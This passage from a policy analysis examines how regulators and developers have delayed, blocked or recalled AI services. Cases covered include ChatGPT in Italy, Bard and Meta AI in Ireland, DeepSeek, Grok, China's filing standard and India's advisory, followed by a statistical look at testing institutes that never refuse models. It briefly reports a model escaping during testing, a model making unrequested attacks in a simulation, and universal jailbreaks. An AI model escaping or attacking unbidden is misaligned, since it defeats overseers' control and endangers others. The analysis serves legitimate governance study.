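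The temporary order had far more practical effect than the fine. It led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month, while the fine came a year and a half later and OpenAI ultimately didn't have to pay it.

### Ireland's questions about Bard and Meta AI

Google had its European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) handled the EU launch of Google's chatbot Bard. Google told the DPC in May 2023 that it planned to launch Bard in June. In the week of the planned launch, the DPC said it had received no detailed briefing or supporting documents, according to RTÉ's *Data Protection Commission delays rollout of Google's 'Bard' AI tool*. Silicon Republic reported that the missing documents included a data protection impact assessment, which sets out a project's privacy risks and how the company will reduce them.

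Google paused the EU launch of its Bard chatbot after Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) sent it a detailed set of questions. Bard reached the EU on 13 July, about four weeks late. By then, Google had made its data notices clearer and let users stop reviewers from reading their conversations. It also agreed to report to the DPC after three months, according to The Irish Times' *Google launches Bard chatbot in Europe* (2023).

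In its public statements, the DPC does not mention an order or an explicit request to wait. Google may have paused because it expected the DPC to object if it launched without answering its questions, especially since Italy had restricted ChatGPT less than three months earlier. Bard is therefore a weaker example of a government-imposed delay than saying the DPC "delayed" it would suggest, but the DPC's questions are still the best explanation for the timing.

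On 15 June, Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023), raised similar questions by requesting Google's impact assessments for Bard and PaLM 2, the model behind Bard. Bard had been available in Britain since March, and the request is not known to have interrupted the service. Regulators' questions have more influence before launch, when a company can avoid a dispute by delaying the release.

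The DPC looked more closely at training when Meta prepared to bring its assistant, Meta AI, to Europe. In March 2024 Meta told the regulator that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. RTÉ reported that the privacy group NOYB urged authorities to stop the plan before a new privacy policy took effect on 26 June. On 14 June Meta agreed to pause the plan.

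Ireland's Data Protection Commission, acting on behalf of other European authorities, asked Meta to delay training its AI models, according to Baker (2024), in *Meta Delays Launching AI Models in Europe Amid Regulator Concern*. Meta also postponed its AI assistant in Europe. The company said it could offer only a "second-rate experience" without local data, in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Meta disappointed that Meta AI can't launch in Europe*. Britain had made a similar request, and its Information Commissioner's Office welcomed the pause in *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024).

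Meta launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025, about nine months after the pause, without having trained it on EU users' posts. Meta could probably have launched a similar version sooner. The regulators' request therefore fully explains the pause in training but only part of the launch delay, because Meta chose to tie the launch to the training.

Meta also complained of unequal treatment. Its *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024) said that Google and OpenAI had already trained their models on Europeans' data. If so, telling the regulator first put Meta at a disadvantage, although its rivals' conduct does not show that its own plan was lawful. Meta later revised the plan, and the DPC asked for a report by October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked (Law Society of Ireland, *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training*, 2025).

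### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Chinese company DeepSeek's free chatbot rose to the top of app-store charts in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked what personal data DeepSeek collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. The companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called the reply completely insufficient and ordered them to stop handling Italian users' data immediately.

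The order gave the Garante less leverage over DeepSeek than the 2023 order had given it over OpenAI. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before, but people who had already installed it still had it. DeepSeek said it did not operate in Italy, so it had little reason to negotiate a return. The Garante is not known to have lifted the order or agreed terms for doing so.

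DeepSeek cooperated more in South Korea. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, recommended that the company suspend the app while it corrected its privacy failings. DeepSeek stopped new downloads on 15 February 2025 and acknowledged that it had not fully considered Korean law. Existing users could still use the app, and the website remained open.

In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. The data included the text of users' questions, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and made other corrections, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

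Neither country could withdraw the model itself, because DeepSeek had published its weights. People could run copies without sending DeepSeek any data, which solved the privacy problem for those users. If the authorities had been worried about the model's capabilities, their measures would have done very little to limit them.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Some of the pictures showed children. On 9 January X limited some of Grok's image features to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make such pictures, but subscribers still could.

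Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed on 11 January. Indonesia's communications ministry called sexual images made without consent a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI. It said the companies' replies relied too much on users to report abuse, and that Grok would stay blocked until it had effective safeguards.

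X announced in mid-January that it was adding technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January. Indonesia restored it on 1 February, after X set out its measures in writing. Indonesia said that it would monitor the measures and could block Grok again.

X also faced pressure from outside the countries that blocked its service. Britain's online-safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. Indonesia and Malaysia made new safeguards a condition of lifting their blocks, but X might well have introduced them anyway.

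Of these cases, Grok is the closest to a testing institute's concerns, because officials objected to harmful pictures that the system produced. They did not need an evaluation to find the pictures, which were already circulating.

### How much power these cases show

A regulator can stop a large developer within days if it has a binding power, can point to a defined legal breach, and governs a market the company wants. In Italy, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT soon after the regulator's order, asked to negotiate within four days, and made changes to get its Italian users back. DeepSeek refused to accept Italian jurisdiction, which shows how much a regulator's power depends on the company wanting the market. A government can instead have internet providers block the service, as Indonesia and Malaysia did, but users can get around the block.

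Many people in Italy got around the ChatGPT ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, a 2023 study by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared software developers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose over the same period. The block inconvenienced determined users, but the inconvenience seems to have lessened within days.

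The block still served the Garante's purpose, because the authority wanted OpenAI to change its practices and losing most ordinary Italian users was enough to persuade the company. A block meant to keep a dangerous ability from criminals would fail much more easily. The few people prepared to hide their location would be the ones officials worried about most, and an attacker abroad would not need to hide it.

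The services' quick return can be read as evidence that the regulators were strong or that they were lenient. The companies changed their products within weeks, which they had not done before the authorities intervened. But most of the changes were notices, forms and filters, which developers could add without retraining a model, and the Garante accepted an age check that relied on users' honesty. If a regulator stopped a model because it could plan a cyberattack, the developer might need much longer to build effective safeguards, and the regulator would need a way to test them.

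Regulators could also establish the breaches fairly easily. The Garante could see that OpenAI's website lacked the required notice, and Indonesian officials could identify the breach by looking at the pictures. Showing that a model is too dangerous would take specialist tests and a legal standard for danger, and neither the GDPR nor the two Asian countries' content rules contain such a standard.

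## Permission before release in China, and India's brief attempt

China applies a written standard to AI services before they launch. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to file a chatbot or image generator with the government before offering it to the Chinese public, whereas a developer in the EU can launch without approval. The Chinese test mostly checks whether a model's answers are acceptable, particularly on politics. It does not measure whether the model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon.

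India announced a permission requirement of its own in March 2024 and withdrew it two weeks later.

### Which services need approval

China's Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, according to AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A company that only lets other firms' software connect to its model also counts as a provider (Library of Congress, 2023).

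An earlier draft would have required a security assessment for every public service. The final Article 17 requires one only for services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization", in the translation published by CYRILLA. Officials seem to read this phrase broadly. The applications on the official lists include a dictionary, an insurance company's assistant and the customer-service bot of the taxi app Didi, which have no obvious capacity to mobilise the public.

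A company can take one of two routes, which Sabio (2026), in *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, sets out for foreign firms:

- **Filing** is for a model that the company developed, fine-tuned or deployed itself. The company applies through the cyberspace office where it is based, and the national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) completes the filing.
- **Registration** is for an application that simply calls a model somebody has already filed. The local office handles it, usually without reviewing how the developer trained the underlying model, according to Sabio (2026), in *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*.

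Once a service is live, its operator has to display the model's name and its filing or launch number.

Sabio writes that the rules generally do not cover internal research or AI systems used only by a company's own employees. His guides come from a consultancy, but this reading fits Article 2, which covers only services to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore use a powerful model on its own code for months without filing it. The procedure also would not normally apply to a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did in July.

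The rules are less clear about developers that publish a model's weights. The definitions refer to services offered through interfaces and do not mention downloads, so publishing weights alone probably requires no filing, but no official text confirms this. If this reading is right, China does not require a filing for the type of release that is hardest to reverse.

### What the test measures

The current technical standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor, lists it as recommended rather than mandatory. It still matters because its stated purpose includes supporting filing and registration.

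The standard defines 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias over ethnicity, belief, gender or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, invading privacy |
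| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

Before training, a developer must sample each source of data and reject any in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters the data it has collected. At least 96% of the filtered items must be acceptable when people check a sample of at least 4,000, and at least 98% when software checks at least a tenth of the data.

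The developer builds three sets of questions to test the finished model. The main set has at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out the 31 risks, with at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The third has at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". This set prevents a developer from passing by training the model to avoid politics altogether.

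In the example below, a developer tests a new chatbot, adjusts it and tests it again. The results are invented, but the sample sizes and pass marks are the standard's minimum requirements.

| Test | Questions sampled | Pass mark | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 900 | 934 | 928 |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 900 | 921 | 915 |
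| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 285 | 294 | 287 |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 15 | 24 | 11 |

The first version is more cautious, but it fails because it refuses 24 ordinary questions, or 8%, and the limit is 5%. The developer then makes the model less quick to refuse. The second version gives slightly more bad answers and answers a few more questions it should refuse, but it meets all four thresholds.

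The 90% pass mark allows one bad answer in ten, but the questions are meant to provoke bad answers, and the standard applies the mark to the model's raw output. The developer then adds filters, including a list of at least 10,000 banned or sensitive keywords that it should update every week. Users of the finished service should therefore see far fewer bad answers than testers do.

The bigger weakness is that the mark is an average over all 31 risks. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern one risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points and could still pass comfortably. An average is a reasonable measure of how often a chatbot is rude or biased, but a poor measure of a rare and very serious danger, where one useful answer to the wrong person may be enough to cause serious harm.

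### How a developer reports its results

The standard's predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), has the same pass marks and describes what a company submits. It was published by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The company can run the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. It marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and attaches evidence. If the company does its own assessment, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance sign the report.

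Developers therefore largely assess their own compliance, although officials can use the same standard to check it. A company that misses a requirement has to explain why, and can describe what it plans to do about it. The overall result is then "partially met". Under the 2024 document, that result does not automatically lead to refusal, so a developer that narrowly missed a pass mark might have been able to negotiate.

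The 2024 document also required any company building on someone else's model to use one that had already been filed. This gives the regulator considerable influence over foreign technology, because a company can't build a Chinese product on an unfiled American model.

### The record since August 2023

The first approvals came about two weeks after the Measures took effect. On 31 August 2023, Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public, and other Chinese developers launched theirs at about the same time.

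The numbers have since grown steadily. The latest figures are from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Cumulative total at | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These are counts of services, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. One company can file several services, and many registered applications can share a model.

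The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October, or more than two a day. The British institute needs one to two weeks to run even its automated tests on a single model and report the results. Chinese offices may have many more staff for this work, and local offices can share it, but the pace suggests that most reviews rely heavily on the developer's own report.

No official refusal of a named service is known. This is weak evidence that officials never refuse, because the CAC lists only completed filings. The lists do not show when officials send an application back for changes or when a company gives up. Companies also adapt before they apply. Sabio advises foreign firms to plan for the filing from the start, since it can affect a product's architecture, hosting and launch date.

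The authorities act against services that skip the procedure. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a law firm's review of 2025, describes a national campaign whose targets included unfiled models. In Shanghai, the cyberspace office had 15 large platforms, among them Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, remove unfiled AI products and other material that broke the rules. By June 2025, platforms in the city had taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline. The review found that most penalties nationwide were for harmful content or missing filings and registrations. So developers can't treat the Chinese procedure as optional, whereas they can, at least formally, decline a voluntary review in the United States.

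### Apple's long wait

The best-documented delay is that of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's devices. Its history shows how long approval can take, although the features are not a frontier model.

Apple announced Apple Intelligence and launched it in the United States in 2024. It began submitting parts of the system to the Chinese authorities in early 2025, and China suspended its review that June, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*. The CAC completed the filing on 8 July 2026, about a year and a half after the first submissions. It announced this a week later, along with services from Huawei, Xiaomi, Samsung and others, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*.

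Apple still could not launch. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) reports that the company needed further clearance, including permits from the industry ministry to put Alibaba's models on iPhones. The Reuters story *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) reports that Shanghai's regulator announced a separate registration for tablets and laptops in November. Apple released a test version to developers that month, and the features were due to reach Chinese users in December.

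The regulator was only one cause of the delay, because Apple also had to find Chinese partners. It settled on Alibaba, with a smaller role for Baidu. The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China* notes that Apple also changed the models behind its wider system during the wait. But MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) reports that Apple briefly switched the features on for some Chinese users in March 2026. If the software was working by then, the missing approval probably explains much of the delay after that date.

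None of these accounts mentions a failed safety test, and the reason for the 2025 suspension is not public. Relations between Beijing and Washington may have played a part. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, visited Beijing with President Trump in May 2026, two months before the approval, but the timing alone is weak evidence of a link. The Chinese version will lack some features, such as Apple's new Siri and its image generator, Image Playground. Officials may have required those cuts as a condition of approval, or Apple may have made them for technical or commercial reasons.

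Most foreign models, including those of OpenAI and Google, are not officially available in China. Neither company is known to have applied for approval, so the absence of their models is not evidence of a refusal.

### How far this counts as safety

Political control is central to the Chinese test. The first group of risks begins with subversion, harm to the national image and separatism, and the questions a model must answer are largely about China. A developer has to train the model to discuss these subjects in a way officials accept. ABC Color describes the duty to respect socialist values as part of Beijing's wider system for controlling online information.

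The test also covers harms that most governments would recognise, so it would be wrong to dismiss the whole system as censorship. The 31 risks include privacy violations, defamation, bad medical advice and "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another", which could apply to a chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt himself.

But the standard tests only whether a model gives unacceptable answers, not whether it has dangerous capabilities. The British and American institutes also test what a model can do with its safeguards removed. A question about making a nerve agent could appear in the Chinese question set under terrorism or national security, and a model that refused to answer would pass, even if it was capable of explaining how to make one. A model with the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra could meet every pass mark if it answered ordinary questions acceptably.

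The 2024 document told developers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test or pass mark to this instruction, and the 2025 standard does not include the instruction among its requirements.

Other 2025 rules did not fill the gap. Mondaq's review covers labels on AI-generated content, protection for children and guidance on handling emergencies. The guidance treats serious violations of socialist core values and large data leaks as major incidents. An October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law stresses ethics and monitoring AI risks, but in general terms.

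The closest to an exception is a draft set of ethics rules that the industry ministry and other bodies put out for consultation in August 2025. Experts would carry out a second review of research on certain systems, including some that make highly autonomous decisions, before a project became a public service. This is still an ethics review, though, and the draft's list of sensitive research did not include models that are good at hacking or biology. In 2026 the CAC added services that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction to its lists, but no new rule is known to have made a filing depend on a test of dangerous capabilities.

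It is also unclear how strictly officials apply the existing rules. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard into English, doubted whether the stricter measures could be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often. The standard requires a company to have a procedure for reassessing its model in-house after an important update.

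China has nevertheless built most of what a government would need to stop a dangerous model before its public launch. Companies are legally required to apply, local offices receive the applications, models are held to numerical pass marks, and companies that launch without approval face penalties. Adding a test of hacking ability to this system would be much easier than creating the system was. The test itself would be the harder part, because it requires specialist staff, time with the model and a decision about how much danger to accept.

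### India's two weeks of required permission

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory calling on online platforms to obtain the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible, and the ministry suggested a pop-up in which users would accept that the answers might be wrong.

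Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) says the advisory came after Google's Gemini gave a politically embarrassing answer to a journalist's question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, as a national election approached. The ministry was already worried about deepfakes and had warned platforms about them in December. Nothing in these accounts suggests that officials had tested a model and found it dangerous.

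Founders of AI companies objected at once. IPRMENTLAW reported that Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". Small companies had particular reason to worry, because almost any new model is under-tested in some sense, and a start-up could run out of money while waiting for an official's answer.

On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. The new version dropped the permission requirement and instead asked platforms to label unreliable models, according to Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*. The law firm AZB & Partners presumed that the ministry was responding to the industry's concerns, in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). No company is known to have received or been denied permission in the two weeks between the advisories.

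Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, reads the withdrawal as a sign of the government's agility. That is partly fair, since ministries often defend a bad rule for years, but the reversal was also easy because there was very little to dismantle. An advisory is not a binding rule in Indian law, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains. The ministry had linked this one to platforms' existing duties under the country's internet rules, which gave large companies a reason to take it seriously, but a company that ignored it could have argued that no law required permission to launch a model.

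The ministry also seems to have had no process ready. The accounts of the advisory mention no test for reliability, no deadline for a decision and no staff to examine applications. Without these, officials would have had to approve models they had not examined or delay every launch while they worked out what to check. China, by contrast, wrote a regulation first and had a technical document with pass marks within about six months.

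The American order against Anthropic had no published safety standard either, but it had the force of export-control law, and Anthropic complied the same evening. Evidently, a government can stop a model for a short time without a test if its order has legal force, but India's ministry had neither a test nor legal force.

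## What the cases share, and how to read the absence of refusals

The table lists the cases roughly by date. The last column rates how strong the evidence is that the named body caused the effect, regardless of whether its reasons were good.

| Case | Who acted | Power | Ground | Effect on release | Duration | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Privacy authority | Binding order | Privacy, age checks | Service withdrawn, returned on conditions | Four weeks | Strong |
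| Bard, EU, 2023 | Irish privacy authority | Questions | Missing privacy documents | Launch postponed | About four weeks | Fair: no public request to wait |
| India's advisory, 2024 | IT ministry | None in law | "Unreliable" models | None known | Two weeks in force | No effect to explain |
| Meta AI, EU, 2024 | Irish privacy authority | Request | Training on public posts | Launch postponed | About nine months | Strong for training, weaker for launch |
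| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | British and American institutes | None | Hacking ability, jailbreaks | None known | None known | No effect to explain |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Privacy authority | Binding order | Privacy | Order to stop serving Italians | No known end | Weak: app left stores a day earlier |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Privacy authority | Recommendation | Privacy | New downloads stopped | About ten weeks | Strong |
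| Apple Intelligence, China, 2025–26 | Internet regulator | Required filing | Not public | Launch waited | About 18 months to first approval | Fair: Apple also changed partners and models |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.5, 2025–26 | British institute | None | Universal jailbreaks | Safeguards changed | No known delay | Fair: mostly OpenAI's account |
| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Communications authorities | Network block | Sexualised images | Service blocked | Three weeks; 12 days | Strong |
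| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic | Own decision | Hacking ability | Selected users only | Under three months, until Fable 5 | Strong for the initial limits |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department | Export control | Bypassed safeguard, foreign military use | Recall | Nearly three weeks for Fable 5 | Strong for the order, disputed on reasons |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | White House, Commerce Secretary | Request | Hacking ability | Delay, approved customers only | Probably up to two weeks | Fairly strong |
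| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI | Own decision | Security breach, hacking ability | Training paused, cyber features limited | Effect on launch unknown | Fair: OpenAI's account |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | British institute | None | Unrequested attacks in simulation | None known | None known | No effect to explain |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | Own decision | Failed safety tests | Version never released | Upgrade 2.5 to 7 weeks late | Fair: OpenAI's account |
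| EU questions to developers, 2026 | European Commission | AI Act | Security, incidents | None known | Continuing | No effect to explain |
| New Claude models, November 2026 | Anthropic | Own decision | Weak misuse classifiers | General releases paused | No fixed length | Fair: Anthropic's account |

### Who acted, on what evidence, and when

Public bodies contributed to ten interruptions or postponements, counting Indonesia and Malaysia separately. Privacy and online-content authorities account for seven, China's internet regulator for one and the US executive branch for two. The testing institutes and the European Commission account for none. Only the two American cases were about what a frontier model could do.

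Test results played a surprisingly small part in these cases. Only the recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed a specific test of a model, and Amazon ran that test. American officials saw GPT-5.6's abilities in advance and compared them with those of Mythos, but no account mentions a failed test. The privacy and online-content authorities did not need to test a model. When government testers found serious flaws in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed its safeguards and launched both without a known delay. The clearest example of a bad test result stopping a launch is GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI itself ran the tests and made the decision.

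Six of the ten government actions came after release and four before. All of the actions after release were binding except South Korea's recommendation. Before release, Irish and American officials asked questions or made requests, and the companies complied. Only China legally required products to get approval before release, and its standard doesn't measure dangerous capabilities. So a government that wanted to stop a dangerous model before launch has had to rely on the developer to agree.

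### Six explanations for an institute that never refuses

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and each predicts something that outsiders could in principle observe.

The institutes have no power to refuse a release, which is enough to explain why the record contains no refusals. A case in which a developer launched a model after testers reported a serious, unresolved problem would be more informative than the absence of refusals. GPT-5.5 comes close, because OpenAI released it although the British institute could not confirm that a universal jailbreak no longer worked. Developers can also hold a model back voluntarily when an institute objects, so the other explanations are still relevant to why no institute's objection is known to have persuaded one to do so.

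Perhaps no model has yet warranted a refusal. Test reports would support this explanation if they placed every model well below an agreed level of danger. The explanation is reasonable for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic judged to be below its own threshold for serious danger. It fits GPT-6 Astra less well, given the model's hacking ability and the attacks it made without being asked in the British institute's simulation. Neither institute is known to have published a standard for deciding whether such findings warrant a refusal.

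Testers and developers may also fix problems before launch, leaving no reason to refuse the release. A dated record of a flaw, its repair and a successful retest would show this. ChatGPT agent is the best example, although the account comes mainly from OpenAI. In its May 2026 announcement, CAISI wrote that its agreements with developers were "driving voluntary product improvements", but named no product or improvement.

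Developers may also hold back before any tester objects. The best evidence would be an internal document showing that staff changed a launch because they expected officials to object. Developers did hold back Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1, but both companies gave their own reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes a milder form of caution. OpenAI activated extra safeguards for GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that either could enable severe harm. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that further tests would show dangerous abilities. All three models went on sale, so this kind of caution leads to safer launches more often than to cancelled ones.

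Governments may have raised objections that stayed confidential, which a leaked test report or testimony from a former official could reveal. Such objections are hardest to rule out in the United States, because CAISI has published no model assessments since June and Altman never said which "many changes" OpenAI made to GPT-5.6 or its launch. CAISI also said in May that its more than 40 evaluations included some of advanced models "that remain unreleased". Those models may have been waiting for their launch dates, but a developer could also have shelved one after a bad result without telling anyone.

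The Fable 5 calls show how easily this could happen. The public learned of the officials' demand because Amodei resisted it and Lutnick issued an order. If Anthropic had withdrawn the model that afternoon, its announcement might have mentioned only a newly discovered flaw, and the episode would now look like self-restraint.

Finally, developers might never submit their riskiest models. Evidence of this would be a dangerous model that turned out to have had no outside test. The British institute did not see Mythos 5.1 before its launch, but that seems to have been because of the White House, and American testers may well have seen it. Models that stay inside a company are a bigger gap in outside testing. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that every major American frontier developer now took part in voluntary government tests.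 The five companies it counted did not include Meta, and a company that takes part may not submit every model, especially one it never plans to sell.

Of the six explanations, the institutes' lack of power has the best support, because the institutes state it in their own documents. Repairs during testing explain a few known cases. Developers are cautious, but there is little evidence that this is because they fear the institutes. Outsiders cannot yet judge how much is hidden by confidentiality.

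### What thirty tests without a refusal can show

Suppose a testing body has examined 30 models and refused none. If it would refuse a fraction *p* of all models, the chance of seeing no refusals in 30 independent tests is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. The rule of three, a shortcut for estimating this 95% upper limit, divides three by the number of tests, which gives 3/30, or 10%. Thirty tests without a refusal are therefore compatible with a body that would refuse almost one model in ten.

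This limit is meaningful only if the body could have refused. Applying the rule of three to CAISI's 40 evaluations would give an upper limit of 7.5% on its refusal rate, but CAISI had no power to refuse a model, and some of its evaluations took place after release.

It also matters whether a refusal would have come to light. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking two questions about any claim that a treatment caused no harm: how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they studied for how long. China's filing lists fall short on the first question because they contain only completed filings. They would show no refusals even if officials rejected half of all applicants. The rule of three would give an upper limit on the refusal rate of about 0.24% for 1,245 services with no listed refusal, but that figure is unreliable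 for this reason.

*Missing data as data* uses burglary as an example. If 99% of a city's residents report that they haven't been burgled, burglary is probably rare there, provided they are telling the truth. If only 10% report this and the rest don't answer, the evidence is much weaker. The record of frontier testing is closer to the second case, because the British institute publishes only some of its results and the American one has stopped publishing.

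A second calculation shows how much a record without refusals should weaken the belief that a tester has a real veto. It starts with a 50% chance that the tester has one. A tester without a veto never refuses a model, so it has a 100% chance of producing such a record. If a tester with a veto would refuse 5% of models, its chance of refusing none in 30 is 0.95³⁰, or about 21.5%. The probability that the tester has a veto then falls from 50% to 21.5/(21.5 + 100), or about 18%.

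Now suppose developers know about the veto and keep doubtful models away from the tester, so that the tester would refuse only 0.5% of the models it sees. The chance of no refusals rises to about 86%, and belief in the veto falls only to about 46%. The first two rows of the table show these results, and the other rows change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption about a tester with a veto | Chance of no visible refusal in 30 tests | Belief in the veto afterwards |
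|---|---|---|
| It would refuse 5% of models | 21% | 18% |
| Developers' caution cuts that rate to 0.5% | 86% | 46% |
| It would refuse 5%, but half of its refusals stay secret | 47% | 32% |
| It would refuse 5%, but the 30 tests are worth only ten independent ones | 60% | 37% |

The numbers are illustrative, and the first three rows are calculated as if the tests were independent, which real tests are not. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, and the three GPT-5.6 models went through the same review, so a body that accepted one model would probably accept the others related to it. Thirty tests of closely related models therefore provide less information than thirty tests of unrelated ones.

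Equal odds would also be a strange starting point for a formal veto, since Britain said from the beginning that its institute had none. The calculation is more useful for an informal veto, where a developer would hold a model back if the institute objected strongly enough. The absence of refusals makes such a veto much less likely if developers submit every model they build, but only slightly less likely if they screen their models before testing, and it is not known which they do.

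### How influence can leave no trace

Political scientists have long known about this problem. In 1937, Carl Friedrich described what he called the rule of anticipated reactions, according to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*. The rule is that people often adjust their conduct to what they expect someone else to accept, so the other person never has to object.

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, gives the example of a president who sends Congress only the bills that most members are likely to support, and Congress passes them all. The president is adapting his proposals to what members will accept, but an observer who counts votes might conclude that he controls Congress. Similarly, a developer that submits only models it expects testers to tolerate would have few or no refusals on record, and the testers would look weaker than they were.

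A year earlier, in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz had criticised how other political scientists studied power. Baldwin explains that their main target was Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, which judged who had power by who successfully proposed or vetoed policies. They pointed out that people can also exercise power by keeping a question from coming up at all, which they called "nondecision-making" in their later article.

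The Bletchley agreement is a plausible example. It left release decisions with developers, so the governments that signed it created testers who never have to decide whether a model should go on sale. Trump likewise declined to create a licensing system in his executive order of June 2026. An absence of refusals in such an arrangement reflects a choice politicians made before the tests began and need not reflect anything about the models.

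Bachrach and Baratz also distinguished power, which depends on a threat of punishment, from influence, which changes someone's conduct without one. The testing institutes by themselves can have only influence. The Commerce Department has power, and the June order made its threats more believable. Bachrach and Baratz observed that using force against one party can make threats against others more credible, which fits OpenAI's position two weeks after Anthropic lost its models.

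Bachrach and Baratz argue that a threat works only if the person threatened knows what is expected, minds the punishment, would lose more by defying the threat than by complying, and believes the other side would carry it out. The American arrangement is weak on the first condition. Developers knew after June that officials could take a model offline, but the testing framework's rules are secret and Lutnick's letters set no technical standard, so developers have to guess what officials want and may guess wrong. Bachrach and Baratz called this "misanticipated reactions", when someone gives way to a wish the other person never had or would never have enforced. A company could delay a useful model for months to avoid an objection that no official would have raised.

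Studies of American regulators show why a controlled agency and an ignored one can look the same. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran examined the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Critics had inferred from the rarity of congressional hearings that Congress let its agencies do as they pleased. Weingast and Moran replied that hearings would also be rare if agencies obeyed, because Congress would have no need to punish them. They called the threat of hearings a "club behind the door" that Congress would have to use less often the more effective it was.

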